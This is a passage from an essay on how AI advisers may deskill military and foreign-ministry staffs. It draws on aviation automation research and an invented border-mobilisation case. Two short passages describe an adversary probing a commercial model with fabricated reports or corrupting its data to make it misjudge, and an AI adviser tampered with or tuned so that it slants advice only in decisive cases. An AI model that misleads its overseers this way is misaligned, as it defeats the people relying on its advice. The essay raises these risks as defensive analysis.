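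China is relying on AI for the opposite reason. According to Richards and Arrington, its procurement documents present AI decision-support partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in the officer corps. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, published in War on the Rocks, counts the articles in the Chinese military's official newspaper that explicitly gave the human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations, and finds 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. In January 2026 the government placed the last two top military leaders with substantial operational experience under investigation. Final authority is of limited use to commanders who have never learned to judge a plan, and officers who use AI to compensate for inexperience may have little chance to gain experience.

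### The case against slow staff work

Canter worries just as much about staffs that change too little. He writes that Pentagon action officers perform essentially the same duties as their predecessors in 1956, and he calls leaving those duties unchanged "a dangerous failure to adapt". The memo that circulated from office to office for weeks gave nobody much practice in strategy. He has also seen late papers do more harm than incomplete ones would have. With several AI agents working at once, one could flag an impossible demand while another alerted the affected offices, so that each office would no longer have to wait for the one before it.

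Doing staff work by hand doesn't guarantee careful thought. Richards and Arrington cite an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs present raw data instead of conclusions. Officers who spend their days assembling slides get little practice at drawing those conclusions.

The strongest figures for advocates of speed come from a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. An AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97% of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, with 48% rated viable. But the software vendor had cleaned and organised the data beforehand, and experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution". The trial is evidence that AI can produce options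 faster from well-prepared data, but it doesn't show how planners used the time saved.

Kahn, who also worked on the aircraft-identification experiments, expects AI, "in a perfect world", to let people spend more time on higher-level strategic choices. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches an F/A-18, because the computer sets the angle more reliably and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Some staff tasks, such as routing memos, may also be better left to AI. Kahn wants adoption to be "neither too slow nor too careless".

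The Pentagon's leaders are clearly more worried about moving too slowly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy calls for an "'AI-first' warfighting force", as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes. Carnegie doubts that the US military can transform so soon, especially where AI has to work with physical equipment. That obstacle does not apply to office chatbots.

One planner has described using the time AI freed for harder thinking. Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps officer at US Forces Japan, and his colleagues planned a campaign with AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude model inside Maven. Denzel (2026), *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, explains that the command had to combine military readiness with managing an alliance and carrying out policy. The planners asked the models for a series of frameworks to define the command's purpose. Each was coherent but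 failed somewhere, usually because it put one of the command's roles above the others. Because each new framework took so little effort to produce, the planners could compare the failures, and they concluded that no single framework would work. They recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions.

Governments promise to use AI this way. The software gave the planners more to think about, and they did not take its answer. But Denzel also saw staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision. A balanced plan can hide that nobody has chosen which objective matters most. He writes that before AI, planning took so much labour that staffs had to dwell on complex issues. That slow work may have given them useful practice, though nobody designed it to.

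Denzel observed a real staff directly, so his account is more relevant than a study of essay writing. But it is one participant's judgement of his own team's work, with no team planning by hand for comparison. He had trained at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies and held planning posts in several commands, so he could probably recognise a bad framework from his experience of building them. A new planner using the same models might have learned to see such flaws sooner, or might have come to believe that the first framework was good enough.

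### Records that would show a loss of skill

Governments publish how many people use a tool and sometimes how many minutes it saves. Neither figure can settle whether Denzel's planners or the staffs he criticises are more typical. Three kinds of record would help more:

| Record | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises without AI | Whether officers still plan as well alone as they once did, and whether newcomers reach their predecessors' level | Officers who know the date can prepare for it |
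| Error logs | What share of the AI adviser's mistakes the staff catch, and how late | Nobody logs a mistake that nobody notices |
| Promotion boards | Whether fewer candidates are ready for senior staff posts | AI may have written the evaluations |

No government is known to publish any of these for staffs that use AI advisers. Armed forces do rehearse for network failures, but publishing detailed results would reveal their weaknesses to adversaries. In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was trying to keep its AI users sharp or even monitoring AI's effects on them. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat settings suggested that, given the urgency, "maybe that hasn't been put in place". Secret records may exist, so the lack of published ones does not show whether skills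 have held up or declined.

Promotion records may already be becoming less useful as evidence of officers' skill. Small Wars Journal published a complaint that the US Army is moving from digital evaluation forms that leaders fill out to ones that AI fills out. Promotion boards would then read fluent evaluations of officers whose own papers AI had also drafted, and would have little chance of noticing lost skill even if they looked for it.

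Defense One reported in the same article that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk and was working to replace them, although military planners were still using them. A staff can therefore lose its AI adviser over a dispute with the supplier, even when the software works. Offices that switch straight to another company's model never have to work without AI. Any office that had to wait a few weeks for a replacement could have compared the plans it made in that time with those it made before it had AI. No such comparison is public.

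## How far political judgment resembles flying

Much of the evidence on lost skill comes from pilots, but political judgment is very different from holding an aircraft at its assigned altitude. Political judgment is the ability to decide well what a state should do when facts are uncertain, aims conflict and other actors respond. Some of the differences make lost skill matter less in a ministry than in a cockpit, and others make it matter more. An invented case helps separate the two kinds.

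A rival state moves 50,000 troops towards the border of a small ally and calls it an exercise. The rival is also pressing the ally for concessions over a gas pipeline. The foreign minister has three days to decide whether to send reinforcements. Her AI adviser drafts an assessment that the mobilisation is probably a bluff, with a 30% chance of an attack within a month. A desk officer who has edited such drafts for three years has to decide whether this one is good enough to send to the minister.

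### Whether there was skill to lose

Pilots who practise can fly by hand. It is less clear that officials who practise can tell a bluff from an invasion.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years asking experts to estimate the probability of political and economic events, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the experts made about 28,000 predictions. On average they were slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) counts 82,361 forecasts, probably because the experts gave a separate probability for each of about three possible outcomes. It reports that the best experts explained no more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while crude algorithms explained 25% to 30% and sophisticated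 ones 47%.

CNN Money went too far when it concluded that experts "don't actually exist". *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that uses Tetlock's data, argues that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Specialists did struggle to beat experts from other fields, but a scholar of Latin America who forecasts events in the Middle East is not a random member of the public. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, draws the milder lesson that experts are bad forecasters but still better than other people. *Long range subjective probability* also followed some of the old questions to 2022, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which states would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

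If the desk officer was never much better than a simple rule at forecasting wars, she loses little by leaving the forecast to a machine. But forecasting is only part of her job, and experience improves some parts more than others. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) offers a way to tell which parts benefit most. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was often right. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. They argue that people develop trustworthy intuition only where the environment contains reliable cues and they can learn those cues through enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Neonatal intensive care nurses met both conditions and could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how.

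Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts at the other extreme, where experience teaches almost nothing because the events are effectively unpredictable. They compare warfare to poker, which is uncertain but regular enough for good moves to improve the odds. Judging a mobilisation that will end in weeks seems closer to playing poker than to forecasting the next twenty years, though poker players get far more practice.

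The two psychologists also cite James Shanteau's 1992 review of professions, which lists test pilots and photo interpreters among those who develop real expertise, and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly despite their experience. The mobilisation file requires both sorts of work, since someone has to notice on a satellite image that the rival has set up a field hospital, which an exercise of this size would not normally need, and someone else has to judge whether the rival's president will give the order. Practice plausibly improves performance a good deal on the first task and much less on the second. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule among professionals. They warn that people who are good at one task often become overconfident about a related one.

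So a ministry should worry more about the officer losing her ability to recognize a field hospital than about her losing her sense of what the president is thinking. It may have its priorities backwards if it automates the reading of images and reports because that work is routine, and leaves forecasting to her because it seems to require wisdom.

Political scientists have also found that experience matters when leaders rely on advisers. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, examines how the balance of experience between leaders and advisers affects decisions in war. Her cases are the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, in which several of the same people advised an experienced president and then his much less experienced son. In *Mitch McConnell thinks you don’t need experience to be president* (2016), a summary for general readers, she writes that experienced advisers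 do not make up for an inexperienced president, partly because a leader who knows the subject can supervise advisers better.

Two wars are a small sample, and the presidents differed in many ways besides experience. The attacks of September 2001 alone could explain some of the contrast. Still, Saunders's findings don't contradict Tetlock's, because she studied supervision rather than the accuracy of predictions. An official may be no better than a well-read amateur at predicting an invasion, yet know that the defence ministry always reports the largest plausible number of tanks. Tetlock's results weaken the worry about lost forecasting skill but not the worry about supervision, which extends to AI advisers because officials must supervise them too.

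### Feedback that arrives late or not at all

A pilot who pulls back too hard on the controls sees the altimeter move within seconds, but a desk officer who assesses a rival's mobilisation may never learn whether she was right. Suppose she writes that an attack is likely, the minister reinforces the ally, and the rival's troops go home. Either the reinforcements deterred an attack or the rival never planned one, and historians might be able to tell which from the rival's archives forty years later.

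Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" from the psychologist Robin Hogarth for situations in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them and his predictions came true. Something similar could happen to a staff if its warning led the government to mobilise, this frightened the rival into striking first, and everyone involved then remembered the warning as a success.

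Clear feedback does not always change people's minds. Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Even after the training school's statistics showed that these assessments were almost worthless, he still felt sure about the next candidate. He named this the "illusion of validity".

Political judgments are also much rarer than landings, which makes skill harder to tell from luck. A short-haul pilot can make ten landings in a week, but an officer might assess only ten mobilisations in a career. Getting seven right would be a respectable record, yet about 17% of people guessing by coin toss would do at least as well.

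Officers who got little feedback on their judgments probably have less skill to lose than pilots, but a ministry would also have trouble noticing the loss. An airline can test an out-of-practice pilot in a simulator and measure the errors in feet and knots. Strategists write confident papers whether or not they are out of practice, so a ministry can't tell from their confidence who has lost skill.

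But some of the officer's feedback is fast. By Thursday she knows whether the second trainload of armour arrived as she expected, and she soon learns whether the embassy's contact was right about the cancelled leave. Tetlock's later work suggests that people can get good at questions of this size. In a tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011, he and his colleagues asked thousands of volunteers questions that mostly resolved within a year, and scored every answer. A small group, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, stayed well ahead of the rest from one year to the next. Ministries rarely score their officers in this way, so the tournament is better evidence of what officers could learn from practice than of how well they predict now. But an AI adviser that keeps the running file on the border will make most of these small predictions itself, and the officer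 will lose that practice.

### A bad paper that reads like a good one

When ice blocked the probes on Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected and the crew knew at once that they had to fly the plane themselves. An AI adviser that has misread a mobilisation gives no such signal, because it goes on producing clear prose. Denzel, the Marine planner at US Forces Japan, expects the most dangerous failures of AI-enabled planning to look nothing like technical breakdowns, because the plans will stay coherent and the assumptions defensible, making it easy for everyone to agree.

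Kahneman and Klein point out that people's confidence in a judgement often depends on how coherent the information is, and much less on how good it is. Flimsy, repetitive evidence therefore makes people overconfident. The draft on the mobilisation might cite five reports that describe the troop movements as an exercise. An officer who reads only the draft would see five sources in agreement, and would have to open them to find that they all rely on the same statement from the rival's defence ministry. Her intuition would not help her notice the problem, because a correct hunch feels the same as a mistaken one.

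Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, add that fluent language leads people to credit a system with capacities it lacks. They study AI in decisions to start wars, and fear that leaders will mistake a statistical output for a reasoned and even an ethical judgement, and so defer to it more readily. They also claim that language models "always make things up" and are sometimes right by coincidence. That claim is a poor guide to how far to trust a forecast, because a model that assigns a 30% probability to events that happen 30% of the time is useful whether or not it understands them. Their concern about deference still holds, since people can be too impressed by a good forecaster as well as a bad one.

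Without an alarm to warn of bad advice, a ministry is therefore worse off than a flight crew. It may not be worse off than it was before AI, because human officers have always written persuasive papers that turned out to be wrong, and nothing warned of those errors either. But a head of department could treat clumsy drafting as a warning sign, and could ask the author how she knew. If he asks an AI adviser the same question, he gets an immediate, well-organised answer that might not describe how the system reached its conclusion.

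Software could provide a partial alarm. A ministry could have several different models assess the same mobilisation and flag any large disagreement for a human. If one model puts the chance of attack at 10% and another at 60%, the officer knows where to spend her three days. The alarm would miss any error that all the models shared. For example, they might all mistakenly treat the statement from the rival's defence ministry as reliable.

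### Disputed aims

A wing has stalled when it no longer produces enough lift, whether or not the pilot agrees. Nobody can define a bad decision on the mobilisation as clearly, because people disagree about what the ally's safety is worth.

In his BBC radio talk *Political Judgement* (1957), the British political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that political action has very few laws and depends almost entirely on skill. He compared the statesman to a driver in desperate haste who comes to a rickety bridge and has no time to calculate whether it will hold. Knowledge of engineering helps the driver only if it has already become something close to instinct. In Berlin's view, successful statesmen grasp what is unique about a situation by fitting together far more details than anyone could list. Horcher (2026) concludes from Berlin's account that similar circumstances need not lead to similar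 results. For example, even if a rival's last three mobilisations were bluffs, the fourth could be an invasion.

Berlin's driver is close to Bainbridge's operator, who also needs knowledge that only use keeps ready. But Berlin doubted that anyone can literally teach this capacity, and compared it with the gifts of novelists. If political judgment is mostly a gift, then drafting briefs never produced it and an AI adviser can't take it away. He did call experience crucial, so he probably thought that practice develops the talent only in people who already have it.

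Berlin's evidence is a list of statesmen, with Bismarck as the favourite, whom he could pick out because they had succeeded. Kahneman and Klein would object that many celebrated hunches owe more to luck than to skill. Berlin remarked, apparently seriously, that people of good judgement seem to be lucky somewhat more often than others. The same pattern would be expected if people infer good judgement from good luck.

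Berlin's standard was whether a statesman achieved his ends, "whether they are wicked or virtuous". The emperor Joseph II of Austria was inept by that test, although Berlin considered him a better man than Frederick the Great. The test offers a way to judge means but not to decide which ends a government should have, and much of the argument in the minister's office will be about ends.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, separate the two more sharply. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as the chance that the rival will attack. By judgement they mean something narrower than Berlin did, namely deciding how much each possible outcome matters. Suppose that an attack on an unreinforced ally would cost 100 units, and that reinforcements would cut this loss to 40 but cost 10 units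 to send. If *p* is the chance of attack, the expected costs are:

Leave the ally as it is: 100 × *p*

Reinforce: 10 + 40 × *p*

At the AI adviser's estimate of 30%, leaving the ally alone has an expected loss of 30 and reinforcing has an expected loss of 22, so the government should reinforce. Suppose another minister believes that sending troops would wreck a disarmament treaty, and puts the loss from sending them at 25 instead of 10. Reinforcing then has an expected loss of 37, so by her estimate the government should stay out. The two ministers agree about the rival and the arithmetic, but they disagree about how much harm sending troops would do, and no satellite image would settle that.

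A draft that reads "probably a bluff; reinforcement not recommended" combines a prediction with a valuation that no minister made. On the first minister's figures, the recommendation is wrong even though the mobilisation is probably a bluff. An officer used to building such recommendations herself knows that they contain a choice, but one who only edits drafts may correct the grammar and leave the choice as it is.

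Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make human judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. How much people have to contribute depends, in their account, on how plentiful the data are and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Goals easy to define | Logistics and administration: machines do well | Targeting: machines may make dangerous errors |
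| Judgement difficult | Intelligence and planning: people and machines together | Strategy and command: people do better |

The mobilisation falls somewhere in the bottom row. There is plenty of data on where the brigades are but very little on what the president intends.

Their essay predates current language models, which can propose a value for the ally's safety as fluently as they can estimate the chance of attack. But a value proposed by a model isn't thereby the government's own. Denzel makes the same point about military campaigns. In his view, no amount of analysis will find the right priority in the data, because someone with authority has to assert it.

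It is some comfort that a machine cannot deskill ministers in political judgement, which was never a matter of technical expertise. But greater demand for judgement does not guarantee a supply of it. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that clear judgement may be missing in war because war is uncertain and full of conflict. Bainbridge's argument suggests it might also be missing because the people who need it have stopped practising.

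### Opponents who learn

Berlin tells a story, which he was not sure was true, about the prime minister Lord Salisbury. When asked on what principle he decided whether to go to war, Salisbury replied that he decided whether to take an umbrella by looking at the sky. The trouble with the comparison is that preparing for war can change the political situation, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather.

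The rival's president may well respond to reinforcements. If they convince him that he must attack now or never, and the chance of war rises from 30% to 60%, the expected loss from reinforcing is 10 + 40 × 0.6 = 34 units, compared with 30 for doing nothing. An assessment that gives a single probability of attack leaves out how much that probability depends on what the reader does. A good officer would ask about this, since she has probably seen a neighbour become alarmed before.

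Opponents can also learn to manipulate the adviser. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that once AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will change the problem by inventing tactics the system has never encountered or by corrupting its data. The rival in this case could buy access to a commercial model like the one the ministry uses, feed it imaginary reports and see which combinations produce the answer "bluff". It could run hundreds of these tests in an afternoon, which would be impossible with a particular desk officer. It might find that field hospitals strongly affect the answer, and hide them until the last night.

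Experienced people can still be deceived, however. Israeli military intelligence had many experienced analysts in October 1973, yet it explained Egypt's build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise until shortly before the attack, because Egypt had repeatedly held similar exercises. In the minister's case, a well-practised staff might also have fallen for the same trick, and an AI adviser that treated repeated false alarms as only weak evidence that the next one was false might have done better.

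Adaptation by opponents also undermines some of the reasons for preferring a machine. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for replacing human judgement with an algorithm include a body of similar cases and a low likelihood that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. An opponent who studies the algorithm will try to bring about such changes.

Lost skill is more dangerous in strategy than in flying because strategy involves an opponent. Ice forms on a plane no matter who is flying it, but a rival who knows that a ministry depends on its AI adviser can time a surprise for a week when the adviser is unavailable, or design one that the adviser will misread. The staff will therefore tend to have to take over when it is least ready. The ministry can respond by changing models or keeping its choice of model secret, and it can retrain a model faster than a generation of officers. But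 it still has to know that the opponent has adapted, and again there is no alarm to signal this.

### Many offices and one adviser

The three pilots on Air France flight 447 had nobody else who could fly the aircraft. A foreign minister who distrusts the assessment can call the embassy in the rival's capital, the defence staff, two intelligence services and the ally. If her own officials have lost their skill, those in another office may still have it, and there is usually a retired ambassador she can ask. In this case the state has three days, which is enough time to find such people.

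This spread of judgement over institutions is probably the best reason to think that a government is less fragile than a cockpit. It protects a government only while the offices reach their views separately. Suppose that the ministry, the defence staff and an intelligence service each misread such a mobilisation one time in five. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three edit drafts from the same model and correct very little, they could all be wrong in nearly 20% of cases. The minister receives three papers in both cases, and three that agree will reassure her more than one would, even when the other two add no new information.

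Groups of advisers had trouble staying independent long before AI. In *Tell It Like It Is*, a study of senior American officials, Kelman, Sanders and colleagues (2014) note that advisers can make up for the limits of a single executive, but that groupthink can prevent this. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, describe groupthink as a desire for uniformity that leads a cohesive group to overlook the flaws in its preferred policy. They also describe the opposite problem, which they call polythink, where advisers' views are so scattered that the group may be unable to act. A shared AI adviser might reduce polythink, because everyone would start from the same facts and terms. But this would also make groupthink harder to escape and harder to notice, since people who have never met would appear to have reached the same view independently.

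Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to spread judgement even more widely. Junior people in the field would have to interpret predictions in light of local politics, and civilians would have to understand technical choices. That could preserve skill by giving more people a reason to exercise it. But they also warn that when everyone shares in a judgement, nobody may feel responsible for it, and that every additional office that can object slows the decision.

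Whether the institutions protect the minister therefore depends on procurement decisions she may never have heard of. An embassy that still sends its own staff to talk to officers' families and railway workers preserves a skill for the whole government. If the ministry closes the section that does this work because the AI adviser can read the local newspapers, all the offices lose the skill at about the same time.

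### If the AI is better even in a crisis

Much of the argument so far assumes that a human will sometimes need to take over, but that may never be necessary. The invented cost example allowed for an AI adviser that misjudges fewer crises than a practised staff would. If that happens, the staff's loss of skill will matter little, like a clerk's loss of skill at long division.

Research on much simpler machines gives the idea some support. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgements with mechanical ones such as statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and people in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference. The formulas did better mainly because they applied weak cues consistently, while people often reached different conclusions when given the same case twice. Judging whether a president is bluffing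 certainly involves weak cues too.

Language models are now serious forecasters. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, models and people estimate the probabilities of future events. Each forecast gets a Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast that a rival will attack scores 0.09 if it doesn't attack and 0.49 if it does. In October 2025, after an adjustment for difficulty, superforecasters averaged 0.081 and the best model averaged 0.101. Those are roughly the scores someone would get by always giving 72% and 68%, respectively, to whatever then happened. The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error, though newer models may have done so already.

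On questions of this kind, the best models could well forecast better than a desk officer, who is not a superforecaster. But the test draws many of its questions from regularly published economic, market and other statistics. It includes few mobilisations, so a model with an excellent average could still predict those poorly. Erskine and Miller report that companies and American special forces have tested systems for predicting adversaries' military aggression, including Taliban attacks. The Taliban attacked often enough to give a system many examples, but states rarely invade their neighbours, and their reasons differ somewhat each time.

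As of 2026, there is much less public evidence on AI's strategic reasoning as a whole than on its forecasting. Denzel, whose planners found their models useful, warns that AI will apply military doctrine neatly to a problem that doesn't fit it, and that commanders may never learn that anything was left out. Joseph Carlsmith, who has written on Berlin and grand strategy, thinks Berlin saw forcing a rigid framework onto a complicated world as the central sin. Human staffs also make this mistake. Nobody has published a comparison of AI and experienced staffs across many real crises, so AI has not been shown to handle crises better, but it would be rash to base policy on the claim that it never will.

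Even if the machine is better, somebody still has to set the aims, as the example of the two ministers with the same forecast but different stakes shows. That doesn't necessarily take a large or practised staff, since a minister could state her priorities and let the machine work out the rest. But in practice people often discover what they want by seeing what they would have to give up for it. The minister may not know how much she cares about the disarmament treaty until an officer points out that reinforcement would break it. An AI adviser could point this out too, if it knew the treaty mattered to her.

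Another reply is that somebody has to answer for the decision. Parliament can question a minister and voters can dismiss her, but neither can do much to a model. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will treat an AI system as if it could bear responsibility, and so avoid their own. But answering for a decision requires authority more than skill. Ministers already answer for the design of submarines, though they couldn't design one themselves. The need for accountability is a reason to keep a person in charge, but it doesn't settle whether she needs people around her who could have written the assessment themselves.

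The need for skill is clearest if the adviser might be serving ends other than the government's. A supplier might have tuned the model to avoid alarming its customers, or an enemy might have tampered with its data. Training might also have given it an unintended bias towards reassuring answers. High overall accuracy doesn't protect against this, because a very capable adviser could be right about nearly everything and slant its advice only in the cases that matter. Go professionals can learn from a stronger program without this fear, because the program is designed to win, which is also the player's goal, and anyone can check the result on the board.

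On the first minister's figures, reinforcing the ally is worthwhile if the chance of attack is above about 17%. An adviser that reported 15% when the evidence supported 30% would reverse her decision. If the rival then attacked, the adviser's defenders could say that events with a 15% chance do happen. From outcomes alone, the government would need about forty comparable mobilisations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could have a second AI system check the first, which might work better than using a tired officer. But someone would still have to decide which system to believe when they disagreed, and two systems with similar training might err in the same direction.

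No ministry sees forty comparable mobilisations, so it can't rely on a pattern across many cases to reveal the bias. To catch it in time, a person or another system has to check the evidence behind a single draft and notice, for example, that the five reports came from one source or that the summary left out the field hospital.

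## Tests of remedies: manual practice, simulation and independent first drafts

An officer who still reads reports herself is more likely to notice that five of them share one source. Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some plants to find this laughable, and said those plants would have to provide simulators instead. Operators may want the practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

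### Bainbridge's remedies

A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, and a faithful copy is needed only to train fast, accurate reactions. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to concentrate on general strategies instead of specific responses. For example, a trainer can present a rare event that the trainee doesn't know about. Written procedures can't cover every possibility either, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

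If a failure leaves a little time, operators can gain more with a response they have practised until it is automatic. Most of the crews who lost their airspeed readings and landed safely did something similar by holding a normal cruising attitude. A foreign ministry could likewise rehearse its first hour, in which staff would call the embassy, ask the armed forces to delay anything they can't undo, and find out who has already spoken to the other government. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would do for failures that unfold within seconds, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

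She also wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual changes and to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until nobody can stop the fault. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. An AI adviser built this way might list the reports it had set aside and let the officer settle each disputed point before it made a recommendation.

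Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators who deal with alarms all day get their practice on the job. Similarly, users of an AI adviser that makes an obvious mistake every week stay alert at no extra cost. If the adviser makes one serious mistake every two years, the ministry has to pay for practice and will find the expense hard to justify.

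### What airlines and regulators changed

In the summer of 2009, within months of losing flight 447, Air France added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed. According to the BEA, pilots practised flying at high altitude in alternate law, approaching a stall until the warning sounded, and landing without airspeed readings.

The French investigators wanted deeper changes because they found that crews were repeating familiar training exercises, which neither developed nor tested their ability to react to the unexpected. They recommended that EASA, the European regulator, bring surprise into training scenarios and require simulators to reproduce abnormal situations more faithfully. Both changes are necessary, since even a perfect simulator won't startle pilots who know which failure is coming, and pilots surprised in an unrealistic simulator could learn the wrong response.

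Regulators also encouraged pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked airlines to promote manual flight when appropriate. EASA followed three months later with non-mandatory recommendations in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013).

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) is more detailed. By then the FAA had added several exercises to its training requirements, including stall recovery and flying by hand without reliable airspeed. It now urged airlines to let pilots occasionally fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, using different combinations of the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight director. Captains were to decide when, based on the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) combined recommended practices for manual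 flying, monitoring and managing automated systems.

No published before-and-after test shows that these measures improved pilots' skills. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, came out three years after the first American alert. It found that the FAA had not evaluated whether pilots were flying by hand any more than before, according to AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills*. PBS reports that two of the nine airlines the auditors visited actively discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. The audit's summary gives the FAA's estimate that automation is in use 90% of the time in flight.

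The case for the reforms also rested partly on a finding that regulators' advisers overstated. A training recommendation on the FAA's safety website cites a simulator study by Casner and his colleagues as concluding that cognitive skills "erode quickly if not practiced". The study had no baseline, so it couldn't show how quickly the skills had eroded. The advice may still be sound, since a few manual approaches in good weather cost an airline very little.

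*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a newer study for the FAA, comes closer to measuring loss of skill. It compared eight pilots who met the legal requirement for recent flying with eight who had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. All flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Skill in gathering, combining and estimating information appeared to fade more easily than skill in predicting, planning and communicating. Some pilots had forgotten how the automatic systems interact or where to find information on the displays, but they still remembered the terrain around Phoenix.

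If staff officers' skills fade in the same order as the pilots' did, the officers would first lose the skills an AI adviser most readily takes over, since the adviser starts by gathering and combining reports. The order is tentative, though, because the groups were tiny and much of the analysis relied on what pilots said aloud as they worked.

Half the pilots had trouble programming or checking a holding pattern, regardless of how recently they had flown, so regular flying may not maintain every skill a pilot needs. Lubold and colleagues recommend continual reinforcement and training in self-assessment, because pilots were sometimes wrong about what they had done. But they didn't give any group extra practice, so they couldn't measure how much it would help.

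Accident rates can't show whether manual practice makes flying safer either. No crash of an American airliner killed dozens of people between February 2009 and January 2025, when an airliner collided with an Army helicopter near Washington. But that period began almost four years before the FAA's first alert about manual flying, and aircraft, warning systems and other training rules also changed during it.

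### Writing an assessment before seeing the AI's

Canter wants officers to work out the basic facts of a problem before they open an AI tool. A ministry could go further and withhold the AI adviser's paper until the officer has written half a page of her own, giving her judgement, a probability and the evidence that would change her mind. She would then have practised making the judgement even if she later adopted the AI's view. After the crash, Air France introduced a similar rule for its pilots, in which the co-pilot speaks first and the captain then makes the final decision.

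Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested rules of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to make meals healthier with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought. If a ministry made the rule optional, the officers who needed it most would probably not follow it.

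Having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's makes them more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A staff would need someone else to compare an officer's assessment with the AI's, or officers might defend what they had already written.

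Recording an answer first didn't lengthen the radiologists' work, but writing half a page on a mobilisation takes longer than marking an X-ray. If each draft takes 20 minutes, an officer who writes three a week would spend an hour on them. The rule is also easy to evade, since an officer in a hurry can have another chatbot write her first draft. Neither experiment followed people for months to see whether the habit preserved their skill.

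A ministry could also date the half-pages and score the small predictions whose outcomes are known within weeks. The British government has already run a forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in which about 1,300 civil servants answered questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan.

### Scheduled work without AI

Scheduled work without AI is the closest equivalent to Bainbridge's spell of manual control in each shift. The FAA's idea of practising with different combinations of aids would also suit a desk officer, and a quiet day is the best time for it, as it is for pilots. One week she could search the files with AI but read and draft herself, and another week she could read the raw cables and let the AI draft from her notes. If she struggled only when she had to choose the cables, her head of department would know which skill to work on.

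The trial at the Central Bank of Ireland gives a rough idea of the cost. If staff mixed the two ways of working on its questions about long reports, they would get these averages:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Average time | Average quality (unaided work = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 minutes | 117 |
| One in ten | about 35 minutes | about 115 |
| One in four | about 37 minutes | about 113 |
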